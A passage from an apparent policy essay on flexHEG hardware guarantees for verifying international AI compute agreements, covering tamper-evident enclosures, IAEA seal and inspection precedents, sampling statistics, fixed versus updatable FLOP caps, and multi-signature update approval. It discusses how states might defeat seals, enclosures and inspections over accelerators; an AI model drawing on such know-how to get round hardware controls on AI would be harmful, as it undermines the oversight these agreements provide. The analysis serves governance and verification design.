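Price is another obstacle. HSM customers buy few units and use them to protect very valuable things, so they will pay a lot for each one. Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate paying 5% extra under regulation. For a $40,000 accelerator, that is $2,000, which has to cover both the enclosure and the guarantee processor. Enterprise HSMs generally sell for more than that. Mass production would lower the price, perhaps by a lot, because much of what HSM customers pay for is software, support and certification spread over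 small production runs.

The flexHEG has an easier task in one respect, because an attacker gains less by opening a single device. A thief who opens the right HSM may get a root key and be able to impersonate thousands of websites, while the owner of a flexHEG would get one unrestricted accelerator, which is no use for frontier training without thousands more.

This advantage disappears if one device holds something valuable to everyone, such as model weights or a signing key shared by many devices. An owner who extracted a shared key could forge reports for every device that uses it. If each device has its own key, an owner who extracts one can impersonate only that device.

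### What a certificate leaves out

A level 4 certificate would be useful evidence that an enclosure has no elementary faults. NIST explains that its certificates show conformance to the standard and do not assess a module's supply chain or its supplier's reputation or ownership. Those are among the first things a rival state would ask about. Reliability matters almost as much as security for a data centre with 100,000 sealed devices, but NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) states that "no reliability test has been performed" and that the agencies give no warranty.

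A certificate also applies only to particular versions. The one for the 4770 lists exact part numbers and firmware versions, and a product may use the FIPS label only while it keeps to a validated version. A flexHEG that received new firmware every three months would repeatedly be running versions its certificate didn't cover. Designers might avoid this by certifying the enclosure and the code that checks updates, then delivering new rules as data for that code to read. This would work for lowering a FLOP limit, but a new method of detecting hidden training would probably need new code.

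The larger difficulty is that a laboratory tests a product against a fixed list of requirements, while a state that owns the devices can choose its own methods and spend years on them. It can take apart hundreds of units to find the sensors, practise on hundreds more, and keep what it learns secret. The lack of any public break of the IBM and Private Machines devices is therefore only weak evidence about what intelligence agencies can do. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours that the US government has more advanced defences of its own, but nobody outside the government can judge those either.

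Suppose a state has an attack that unlocks one device in ten and destroys the other nine. The attack would probably fail against a single HSM holding the only copy of a key, but used on 100,000 accelerators it would yield about 10,000 that work without restrictions. At $40,000 per accelerator, the hardware cost would be $400,000 for each one unlocked. Few owners would think that worthwhile, and inspectors would probably notice 90,000 ruined devices. But if practice raised the success rate to nine in ten, the hardware cost would fall to only about $44,000 per unlocked accelerator.

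The parties to a treaty would therefore want to know how quickly attackers improve, and how much it costs them to open each further device once they have a working method. A pass at level 4 doesn't measure either. A better test would be to give several skilled teams the full design, a few hundred devices and a year or more, then measure how many devices they could open and at what cost.

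## What do nuclear seals and inspections show?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used seals since the 1960s to check that states are not secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons. The seals are meant to reveal entry rather than prevent it, by leaving a sign that an inspector can find on the next visit, which may be years later. A tamper-evident flexHEG would also depend on inspectors to find signs of tampering.

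### Seals and cameras between visits

States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors measure it to check. Measuring everything again on each visit would be slow, and some of the material is too radioactive to approach. The IAEA therefore seals containers and points cameras at them, a method known as containment and surveillance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that if the seals and cameras indicate that nobody has had access to the material, inspectors can conclude that their last count is still correct. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

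The traditional seal is a copper and brass cap, about the size of a coin, that closes over the ends of a wire looped around whatever needs protection. Each one has unique markings on its inner surfaces. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, an inspector looks for damage to the wire and the container, then cuts the wire and takes the seal to the agency's headquarters in Vienna for verification.

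Its replacement is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and, like the metal cap, needs no battery. Inspectors can verify it on the spot. They take three reference photographs when attaching the seal, then compare them with new ones on a later visit, using a special reader. The IAEA planned to expand the new seal's use from 2023 and eventually retire the metal cap.

Electronic seals monitor themselves. In one type, a battery-powered unit periodically sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre and registers a break if the light does not return (Johnston, 2006, *Tamper-Indicating Seals*). Fibre seals can also work without power, in which case an inspector photographs the end of a fibre bundle and later checks whether it still looks the same.

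Cameras cover periods when a container has to be open. Refuelling a reactor can take weeks, and the IAEA records the work with cameras and radiation detectors so that inspectors don't have to be there the whole time. It receives the data remotely or reviews it at the site. The agency also seals the cameras, since a host could otherwise interfere with them.

In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, which took 14,302 days. The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 verifications in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

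A broken seal means that inspectors can no longer rely on their old count, though it doesn't prove theft. They have to find out what happened and measure the material again. The IAEA can make such gaps less likely by using two independent methods on the same material. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) mentions a new dual system at a dry storage facility in Brazil. If a state removes all the seals and cameras, outsiders have only indirect evidence. Anna Erickson of the Georgia Institute of Technology gives the example of North Korea's weapons programme, which the rest of the world now follows through satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

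A broken seal would be a more serious problem for an AI agreement than for a nuclear one. Inspectors can reweigh plutonium to learn whether any is missing. If they find an opened flexHEG, they can confirm that the accelerator is still there, but they can't determine what it has computed since its last trustworthy report.

### How easily seals can be defeated

A team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent years testing seals. To defeat a seal, the team had to remove it and then put it back or replace it without an inspector noticing. In an early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported defeating all 94 designs they examined. The attacks used tools that anyone could buy, took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes, and cost between $0.15 and $750. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia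 and Pacheco (2002) added 198 seals to the earlier work and again defeated every one.

By 2006, the team had intensively studied 244 seal designs, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. One practised person could defeat half of them in 43 seconds or less, and all of them within about half an hour. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5 for the first attack and five cents for each later attack on the same kind of seal. On average, each extra dollar spent on a seal added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it.

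These results are old and predate the IAEA's new seal, but they are still a reason not to judge a seal by its price or its electronics. Johnston found that inspectors sometimes trusted an electronic reader even when the seal had visible signs of tampering. About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures. These were often changes in how people installed or checked the seal, such as giving inspectors a genuine one for comparison. According to the 2002 study, users almost never made such changes.

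Johnston thought the main weakness of conventional seals was that they have to preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit. His team's prototypes instead stored a secret when the seal was installed and erased it if anyone got in, so an intruder would have to guess the missing secret to hide the break-in. The chance of guessing a four-byte secret correctly is 1 in 4.3 billion. The inspector had to report the secret to headquarters, which also proved that the inspector had checked the seal.

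An enclosure that erases its attestation key works on this principle. It has a clear advantage over one that only shows scratches, if the attacker cannot copy the key before the device erases it.

### Defeating one seal and defeating thousands

The case for tamper-evident flexHEGs rests on the difficulty of opening thousands of devices unnoticed, so a few defeated seals would not undo it. At 43 seconds and five cents of supplies per seal, one person could defeat 10,000 seals in about 120 hours for $500. The attacker would also have to alter the electronics inside every device and close it up again, which would take much longer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices could log when they are switched off, and that owners would have to explain the gaps. Cameras would monitor the racks, and each technician involved could become a whistleblower.

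Inspections could expose large-scale tampering even if inspectors noticed only one in 100 of the tampered devices they checked. If an owner had altered 10,000 of 100,000 devices, about 3,000 random checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

This argument fails if the inspectors' method cannot detect the attack, because they would then miss every altered device, however many they checked. An average success rate can hide this problem. Inspectors who always recognise one kind of attack and never recognise another might catch half the altered devices in a trial, but a real cheater would use only the second kind. The parties would therefore have to keep testing the inspection method against new attacks and vary it from visit to visit.

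The nuclear record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never carried them out. The well-known failures involved undeclared facilities, which had no seals. In three of the four states where the IAEA investigated such sites, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies.

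The combination of seals, cameras and measurements may have deterred states from diverting nuclear material, or building a secret facility may have looked easier. Either way, states have seldom seriously tried to defeat the seals in the field, so the record provides little evidence of how well the seals would work against a state that did.

### How many devices to check

If 1% of devices have been altered and an inspection always reveals it, a random check has a 99% chance of landing on an intact device. The chance that 299 checks in a row all do so is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. The general formula is

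checks = log(1 − desired chance of detection) ÷ log(1 − share altered × chance that inspection reveals it).

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection.

| Share of devices altered | Inspection always reveals it | Inspection reveals it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For a large fleet, the number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of altered devices, not the fleet's size. But a cheat probably needs a certain number of altered accelerators, which is a smaller share of a bigger fleet. If 1,000 are enough, they make up 1% of a fleet of 100,000 but 0.1% of a fleet of one million, so inspectors need ten times as many checks for the larger fleet.

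Baker considered an extreme case in which the world has 2.5 billion AI chips and a violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the violation. For comparison, he roughly estimated that the IAEA examines 140,000 items a year when it takes inventories at nuclear facilities.

If the altered devices could do serious harm within three months, inspectors would need to repeat the 299 checks every three months, or make about 1,200 checks a year. Random checks are almost useless when a single altered device is enough to do serious harm, as it may be for stealing a model's weights. If one device among 100,000 is altered, 299 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

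Sealing whole racks reduces the number of seals but hardly changes the number of checks. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs fills about 1,389 racks of 72. If an owner has altered 14 racks, about 1%, inspectors have to examine about 270 racks, nearly a fifth of the fleet, to have a good chance of finding one.

Accidental damage can look like tampering. If accidents leave suspicious marks on one enclosure in 1,000, about a quarter of rounds of 299 checks will find at least one enclosure damaged by accident. Inspectors would need a way to investigate these cases, probably by examining the device closely and drawing a larger sample, before anyone accused a state of breaking a treaty.

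It is also uncertain how well inspectors would recognise tampering. Johnston describes a test in which 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference tried to identify which food and drug packages someone had opened. They did no better than random guessing, although a student had prepared the packages quickly with ordinary tools. Checking more devices would not help inspectors with that success rate, because they would be as likely to flag an intact device as an altered one.

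### Devices reported lost or broken

All of this assumes that inspectors can examine any device they choose. Suppose an owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 devices and inspectors pick 299 to examine. On average, only about three of those will be altered. If the owner can withhold those three by claiming they broke and were scrapped, inspectors will find no altered devices.

The register must therefore close before inspectors draw their sample, and any device the owner cannot produce must count against the owner. Baker proposes a similar rule for chips in transit. Data centres and storage sites would have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so they could not always claim to have just shipped the ones inspectors wanted to see.

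An owner could also report the altered devices as failed a few at a time, hiding them among genuine failures. At the Llama 3 rate, a fleet of 100,000 devices would be expected to have 13,000 faults a year. If a quarter of those were permanent, the owner would retire about 3,250 devices a year for genuine faults. Adding 1,000 false reports would raise this by 31%, which might pass for a bad year, since the hardware fault rates in Meta's two clusters differ by more than 31%.

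The cautious approach is to assume that every missing device has been altered. If 2,000 devices are missing and inspectors find nothing wrong in 299 random checks of the other 98,000, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those, or 980, are altered. With the missing devices included, the total could be as high as 2,980. More checks can reduce only the 980, so getting the total below 2,000 requires accounting for missing devices.

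Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Baker adds that inspectors could watch the destruction, or that owners could be required to store old chips until they were obsolete. Storage avoids the need for a destruction plant, but someone has to keep inspecting the stored chips, and obsolete chips may still be useful for running models.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

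Whether the host or the inspector supplies an instrument, the other side has a reason to distrust it. The host may fear that it secretly records more than it should, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged it to give false readings.

Under START I, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, the host country escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel, provided some of their equipment and checked the rest. The inspectors could test the equipment on objects with known properties to check for sabotage. At a few missile factories, each side also stationed 30 monitors who watched the exits without going inside. They measured vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile, and used an X-ray scanner only when simpler methods were not enough. Baker takes these cases as evidence that states can accept inspectors near very sensitive sites.

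A radiation detector can confirm that a closed container holds plutonium from a weapon, but its detailed readings are secret because they could help reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier encloses the detector and its electronics in a system that shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 so that the agency could verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning the secrets of how the weapons were made. They developed an approach and demonstrated equipment, but never put either into routine use. From 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway designed an information barrier together, so that a state with nuclear weapons and one without them could both examine how it worked.

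A guarantee processor is also an information barrier, since it releases only an agreed statement about private data. But it is much harder to audit than a plutonium detector, which checks only a few fixed physical properties. The idea of pairing processors from rival blocs is another response to the same distrust.

Inspecting the enclosure should be easier, because the inspector only has to examine the outside of the box, and its design would be public anyway. The host could erase the model weights before the inspector handled the device. The parties could also have several identical inspection tools made, use one chosen at random and let the suspicious side take another apart. Cameras are more awkward because they stay in place while the cluster is working. Aarne and Petrie say that the video must show tampering without leaking information about the computations.

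Baker argues that verifying AI treaties would be no harder than verifying past nuclear agreements if work of this kind first produces secure, affordable and private ways to check the chips. The nuclear precedents show that states will sometimes accept intrusive inspections, but they do not provide the technology for checking chips.

### Where chips differ from nuclear material

A data centre with 100,000 separately sealed accelerators would have almost four times as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Random sampling makes the number of seals manageable, but inspectors would still have to supervise repairs. At the nine supervised rack openings a day estimated earlier for a site of this size, they would attend about 3,300 a year at this one data centre, slightly more than the IAEA's total number of field verifications in 2023.

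The nuclear industry expects a smaller version of this problem at Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where workers will seal and unseal transport casks about once a day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* notes that the IAEA currently lets operators apply seals or remove them, but not both. An AI agreement could similarly let a data centre's technicians open a rack on camera but require an inspector to reseal it. Until the inspector arrived, however, the rack would be out of service and the technicians would be alone with its contents.

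Accelerators also become outdated quickly. If owners replaced them every three years, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 33,000 devices a year and gain as many new ones, far more than it would lose to faults. Inspectors would have to track all of them. But rapid replacement could also allow an improved enclosure with each generation, so an attack developed for the old one would lose its value as the old chips did. The IAEA's metal cap, by contrast, has been in use for decades, which has given adversaries a long time to study it.

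Unlike nuclear material, chips can also report their own status. If they sent the regular "all OK" signals described earlier, inspectors could first visit the devices that weren't sending them, and use random checks on the rest to test whether their signals were genuine.

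## Why make the rules changeable?

The flexHEG's designers want rules that can change. Manufacturers could instead build a guarantee processor whose rules never change. The factory would write in one limit, such as 10^26 FLOP per model, and leave out the keys and signature checks that updates need. This device would be simpler, and its owners would have less to fear from it.

### Unknown dangers, late agreements and mistakes

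Petrie and colleagues discuss dangers they call speculative to varying degrees, including terrorists using AI to develop weapons, loss of control over advanced systems, unsafe military AI and sudden shifts in the balance of power. Each needs a different rule. For example, a limit on training does little to stop a terrorist who runs a stolen model, but a rule that powerful models may run only on approved devices might help. The argument is that nobody knows which dangers will prove real, so the hardware should be able to support rules nobody has written yet. Aarne and Petrie expect people to fully understand the risks only as those risks begin to appear. By then there may be little time to make new chips or negotiate a treaty for each problem.

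Another argument is that states may be able to agree on a mechanism before they can agree on rules. The hardware takes years to develop and install, while governments may see no need for common rules until something goes badly wrong. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path in which companies first install the hardware to protect their models from theft and to satisfy export controls. If states later want a treaty, much of the equipment is already in place, and they have to decide what it should check. This works only if the hardware is not built to enforce a single rule chosen in advance. It also assumes that states will accept hardware without knowing its future rules, but a cautious government might prefer one narrow limit that it has read in full.

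A more ordinary reason for updates is to correct mistakes. Complex devices have flaws that their makers discover only after selling them, so somebody must be able to repair those flaws. Aarne and Petrie extend this argument to the rules, which may need changes to keep doing what the parties intended as developers find ways around them. An essay from the think tank IFP, by a co-author of the flexHEG reports, makes updates a design requirement for similar reasons.

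Updates could also relax a broad restriction. After an AI disaster, governments might be sure that some large computations were dangerous without knowing which ones. Aarne and Petrie imagine a ban on all work above a moderate number of FLOP, with exceptions added later for particular kinds of work. The restricted chips might go first to data centres that only run approved models, and research would move to them as the exceptions grew. A permanent ban would also block large harmless jobs, such as scientific simulations, for as long as the chips lasted. States may accept a strict rule more readily if they can loosen it later.

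### A fixed cap and falling training costs

The remaining argument is that technical limits go out of date while the chips are still in use. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the computation needed for a given capability falls. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that it halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. If we round this to eight months, there are six halvings in four years:

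10^26 ÷ 2^6 = 10^26 ÷ 64 = about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose the parties chose a cap of 10^26 FLOP because they thought a model trained with that much would be dangerous. Four years later, a developer could match that model with 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/64 as much. To keep blocking such models, the parties would have to lower the cap to that level.

Newer estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found four- to fivefold yearly gains by comparing other models' capabilities with those of two generations of Meta's Llama. Tadepalli's average of four estimates, with half the weight on the cost of running models, is about 2.5-fold a year.

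The lowest figure, about 1.9-fold a year, comes from an experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 44-fold in six years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after four years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
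|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 8 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli's average | 2.5-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 5-fold | 1.6 to 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10^22 |

Epoch AI's guess is the most relevant to a cap on all training because it tries to include post-training, later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one, but it is an informal judgement based on poor data. Patel and Han measured more directly, but they left out post-training and only went up to 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the cap.

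The size of a training run may affect the rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older type of language model with the Transformer, the design behind current ones. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A rate measured on the largest models may not hold for much smaller ones, so the last row of the table could be too low. Even at Patel and Han's rate, the cap would be about 12 times too high after four years.

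Lowering the cap would not solve the problem permanently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors have to monitor more computing as training becomes more efficient. If training needed only 10^22 FLOP, a single server with eight H100s could do it in about 18 days, assuming it ran at 40% of its top 8-bit speed. Enforcing a cap that low would mean policing almost every AI server in the world.

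Aarne and Petrie don't think an agreement has to hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. Better methods also improve the largest models, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use their models to build defences. Aarne and Petrie therefore think it is enough to govern the frontier as it moves, and that the parties might sometimes want to raise a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for four years, a threshold that once singled out the largest runs would also catch runs 625 times smaller than the largest. The threshold could then no longer pick out the frontier, while still being too high to block dangerous models.

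The factory could instead program the cap to fall on a schedule, which would need only a reliable clock. But the schedule would rely on a forecast that could be wrong. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text before post-training. The models' prediction error, called loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Efficiency is not necessarily improving seven times faster, since using more computation also reduces loss, but the change suggests that it is risky to fix a schedule years ahead based on past trends.

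### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability after pretraining, the initial stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

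A cap on pretraining compute alone would not cover reinforcement learning. A flexHEG that counted all training compute would include it, but the cap would still weaken if reinforcement learning produced more capability per FLOP. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests.

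Developers can also use more computation after training, by letting the model reason for longer or having it attempt a problem many times and choose the best answer. A training cap doesn't cover this, so a model well below the cap might do work that used to require a larger one. The parties could respond by limiting how many accelerators may run one model together, or by requiring a safety test before a large deployment. They might be able to add such a rule to existing devices through an update, but not if the devices can only count training FLOP.

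Developers also disagree about what to measure. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that loss is a better guide than computation alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. States that had fixed a FLOP cap in hardware could not switch to a better measure until they replaced the chips.

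### The H800

US export controls led to a chip limit that was fixed at manufacture. Rules issued in October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had about half the H100's link bandwidth and was legal to export. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reduced the traffic between chips and scheduled the work so that the chips could keep calculating while data moved between them.

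DeepSeek trained a strong model without breaking the limit on link speed. In October 2023, the US government changed its definition of a restricted chip. Aarne and Petrie think the new definition covered the relevant chips, because widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. But the change didn't affect the H800s already in China, and DeepSeek released V3 more than a year later. If those chips had been equipped with flexHEGs, an update might have restricted how many could work together.

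This is evidence against fixing a limit on one feature that engineers can work around. It is much weaker evidence against a fixed cap on training computation, because the H800 had no such cap. An updatable rule about link speed would also have failed until somebody noticed the problem and corrected the rule. The slow links may still have hindered DeepSeek's training of V3, since there is no matching run on H100s for comparison. An updatable H800 might also have sold poorly, because Chinese companies would have had good reason to avoid a chip that Washington could restrict after the sale.

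### The case for fixed limits

A fixed rule is easier to audit. Inspectors can study it once and then only have to check that each device matches the design. A counter with a permanent limit might even be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it works as intended. An updatable device also needs code to receive updates, check signatures and reject old versions, and any of these parts could contain a flaw. Suspicious governments would have to examine new code with each update, perhaps every three months for as long as the chips are in use.

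Fixed limits also need no standing authority. If rules can change, somebody has to guard the signing keys and decide what to sign for decades. The authority's members may quarrel or stop funding it. A fixed limit would keep working, and no state could hold up everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

A device that cannot accept new rules also prevents anyone from tightening the limit for political ends. Aarne and Petrie describe how states with enough votes could write a rule that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival, perhaps to make that rival share its technology. Even if devices could restrict their own future updates, as Dalrymple hoped, Petrie and colleagues see little guarantee that rule-makers would limit their own power.

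A fixed limit would also give owners more certainty, because they would know before buying what an accelerator will be allowed to do in three years. Under updatable rules, someone who pays $40,000 for one, or a bank that lends money for 100,000 of them, would have to guess the outcome of future negotiations between states. With a fixed limit, a government would also know exactly how much freedom it was giving up.

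Supporters of fixed limits can propose two ways to deal with limits becoming outdated. Each new generation of chips could carry a new limit, or the parties could choose a low limit at the outset. But a low limit would ban many training runs years before they became dangerous. If the computation needed to train the dangerous model halved every eight months, a cap would have to start at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to still block that model after four years.

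### Which arguments require updatable rules?

| Argument | What it supports | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are unknown | Updatable rules, if chips are to enforce the response | A broad operating licence |
| Thresholds go out of date | At least a changeable number | A licence, or new chips if progress is slow |
| Flaws need repair | Updatable security software | None for chips already in use |
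| The mechanism can come before the rules | Updatable rules or updatable checks | A broad operating licence |
| Blunt restrictions can be relaxed | Updates that only loosen the rules | A licence, or less restricted new chips |

How well replacing old chips can solve the ageing problem depends on the rate of progress. If owners replaced their chips every three years, a cap set at manufacture would be about 7 times too high by the end of that period at Patel and Han's rate, but 1,000 times too high at Epoch AI's. The parties might tolerate a factor of 7 but are unlikely to tolerate a factor of 1,000. Old chips would also remain usable after their owners had bought new ones.

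A licence is more flexible. The device could have a permanent rule that any training run above 10^24 FLOP needs a signed licence, and the issuer could change its standards without changing the device. This would keep an outdated threshold from being a problem and allow the restrictions to be relaxed gradually. But it covers only the activities that the device was built to recognise, so a licence for training would not control heavy computation when a trained model is run. Requiring a licence for any use of the device would cover new dangers, but it would also let the issuer switch the device off. For anyone worried about political abuse, that is worse than a common ruleset that several rival states have to approve.

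If devices only prove claims, a cap that changes over time does not need to be built into the hardware. The parties can write a new number into their agreement, and each owner can prove that its models stayed below it. Updates would still be useful for adding new kinds of proof. The case for updatable rules is therefore strongest when the chips themselves must block work that nobody yet knows how to define.

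Security repairs don't logically require changeable rules, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Whoever can replace all of a guarantee processor's firmware can also remove the cap or add a new one. To prevent this, designers would have to put the rule in circuits or code that no update could change, so any mistake in it would be permanent. If the parties to an agreement fixed its rules but allowed security updates, they would still have to decide who could sign the updates.

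## Who must agree to a rule change?

A guarantee processor can't judge whether an update is wise. It can only check that enough recognised parties have signed it.

### Counting signatures

Petrie and Aarne set out this check as a short piece of pseudocode, an informal notation for explaining a program. The program needs the new firmware file, some signatures labelled with their signers' names, a stored list of recognised signers with their public keys, and the number of approvals required, k. It then works as follows:

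1. It calculates the file's hash. Any alteration to the file would give a different hash.
2. It takes a signature and looks up the signer's name. If the name is not on the stored list, it skips the signature.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted a valid one from that signer.
4. Otherwise, it uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the hash, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
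5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

Without step 3, one party could submit its own signature k times. The program checks for duplicates by name, so a party whose key was on the list under two names would still count twice. Auditors would need to look for keys listed twice and confirm that only an approved update can alter the list or k.

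Each signature covers only the file's hash, so the file must include everything the approvers mean to approve. It needs a version number, because signatures on an old file remain valid and an owner could otherwise reinstall last year's rules. Rollback protection compares that number with one in the device's secure memory. The file must also name the class of device it is for, or an owner could load training chips with the looser rules meant for chips that serve users. If the rules expire, the signed file should also include the expiry date so that the owner can't change it.

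The approvers might also sign two conflicting updates. The threshold should be more than half of the approvers, so that two separate groups can't each approve their own rules. If six of nine signatures are required, for example, at least three approvers would have to sign both updates (6 + 6 − 9 = 3). As a further safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates, though they leave the details to further research.

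### Unanimity among a few approvers

For a treaty, Aarne and Petrie start with a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign each rule change. The factory would put their public keys into every device. Each approver has a veto, so no group can use the rules against a rival that is also an approver.

The drawback of requiring unanimity is that even the approver least worried about the danger must consent to a new restriction. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP, and the lowest caps that three approvers would sign are 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. Under unanimity, the cap can't go below 10^26. If two signatures were enough, it could fall to 10^25. Adding approvers makes this worse, because a larger group is likely to include someone more tolerant of risk.

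When the parties want to relax a rule, the most cautious approver is in control instead. Unanimity therefore favours whatever rule is already in force, and the choice of the first ruleset matters a great deal. (If rules expire, a refusal to sign could also shut down the chips, which gives each approver a different kind of leverage.)

Unanimity is also harder to reach in a larger group. If each approver had an independent 90% chance of supporting a proposal, three would all agree 73% of the time and nine only 39%. A requirement for at least six of the nine to agree would be met 99% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

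Smaller states have little reason to join a system run entirely by large ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one approver. The bloc could hold a single key and decide by its own procedure when to use it, but its members would then have to trust whoever keeps the key. Alternatively, the device could store all the members' keys and treat the bloc as approving if, say, 11 of its 20 members had signed. That would make the device's code a little more complicated.

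### Votes and vetoes

The alternative is k-of-n voting, in which a rule change passes if at least k of the n votes approve it. Blocking a change therefore takes n − k + 1 votes. If six of nine equal votes are needed, for example, a change can still pass with three refusals but not with four. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs n − k votes to block new rules on its own, which is one too few.

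States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some large companies might also be able to negotiate a vote. The simplest way to give a state more votes is to give it several keys, since the program then needs no changes. A state has a veto if everyone else's votes add up to less than k. The table shows how small changes affect a state called A.

| A's votes | Everyone else's votes | Votes needed | Does A have a veto? |
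|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Yes |

If the other members can still reach six votes without A, an extra vote does not give A a veto. A gains a veto only if the threshold rises or another member loses a vote.

Weighted voting can also give a state a vote that never affects the result. If two powers have four votes each, a small state has one, and a rule change needs six, the two powers can pass any change together, and neither can pass one without the other, even with the small state's vote.

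Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, since the others might otherwise collude against them. In practice, k-of-n voting might then work much like requiring unanimity among the large powers, plus votes from some smaller states. Some states might still accept a system without vetoes to keep any one country from becoming too powerful, especially if they did not know which country that would be.

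### Different thresholds for different changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to a number within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than an update to the whole system. With nine equal votes, the thresholds might be:

| Change | Example | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| A number within an agreed range | Moving the cap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | 5 |
| A new rule | Limiting how many accelerators may run one model | 7 |
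| The signers or the thresholds | Replacing a state's key | 8 |

The device can easily enforce the first row. The number arrives in a small data file, and the guarantee processor checks that it is within the range. New code is harder to limit because it could remove a fixed cap or replace the list of signers, which could let seven parties get around the threshold of eight. To prevent this, the list and the code that counts signatures have to be stored where an ordinary update can't change them.

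The power to change the list matters most because every other protection depends on it. A state's veto over rules gives it little protection unless it can also veto changes to the list. Suppose a new rule needed eight signatures but a new list needed only six. Six allies could remove the other three parties, lower the thresholds and then pass any rule they wanted.

If every approver must approve a new list, they cannot replace a lost key, because its owner can no longer approve the change. If each of nine approvers had a 1% chance of losing its key each year, the chance of at least one loss within five years would be 36%. A system that required six of the nine approvals would keep working after three losses, but a thief would need to steal only six keys instead of nine. One remedy is to let each approver replace its own key, and nobody else's, by signing with a recovery key that it stores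 separately.

Devices that have been in storage may also miss a change of signers. The Update Framework, an open-source system for securing software updates, handles this by having devices check each list of signers in order. Each new list needs enough signatures from the keys on the previous list as well as from its own. This is a useful precedent for the mechanics of multi-party approval but weaker evidence about the politics, because the people who hold keys for a software project usually want it to succeed, while the approvers of AI rules might be rivals.

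### Signatures that have to last for years

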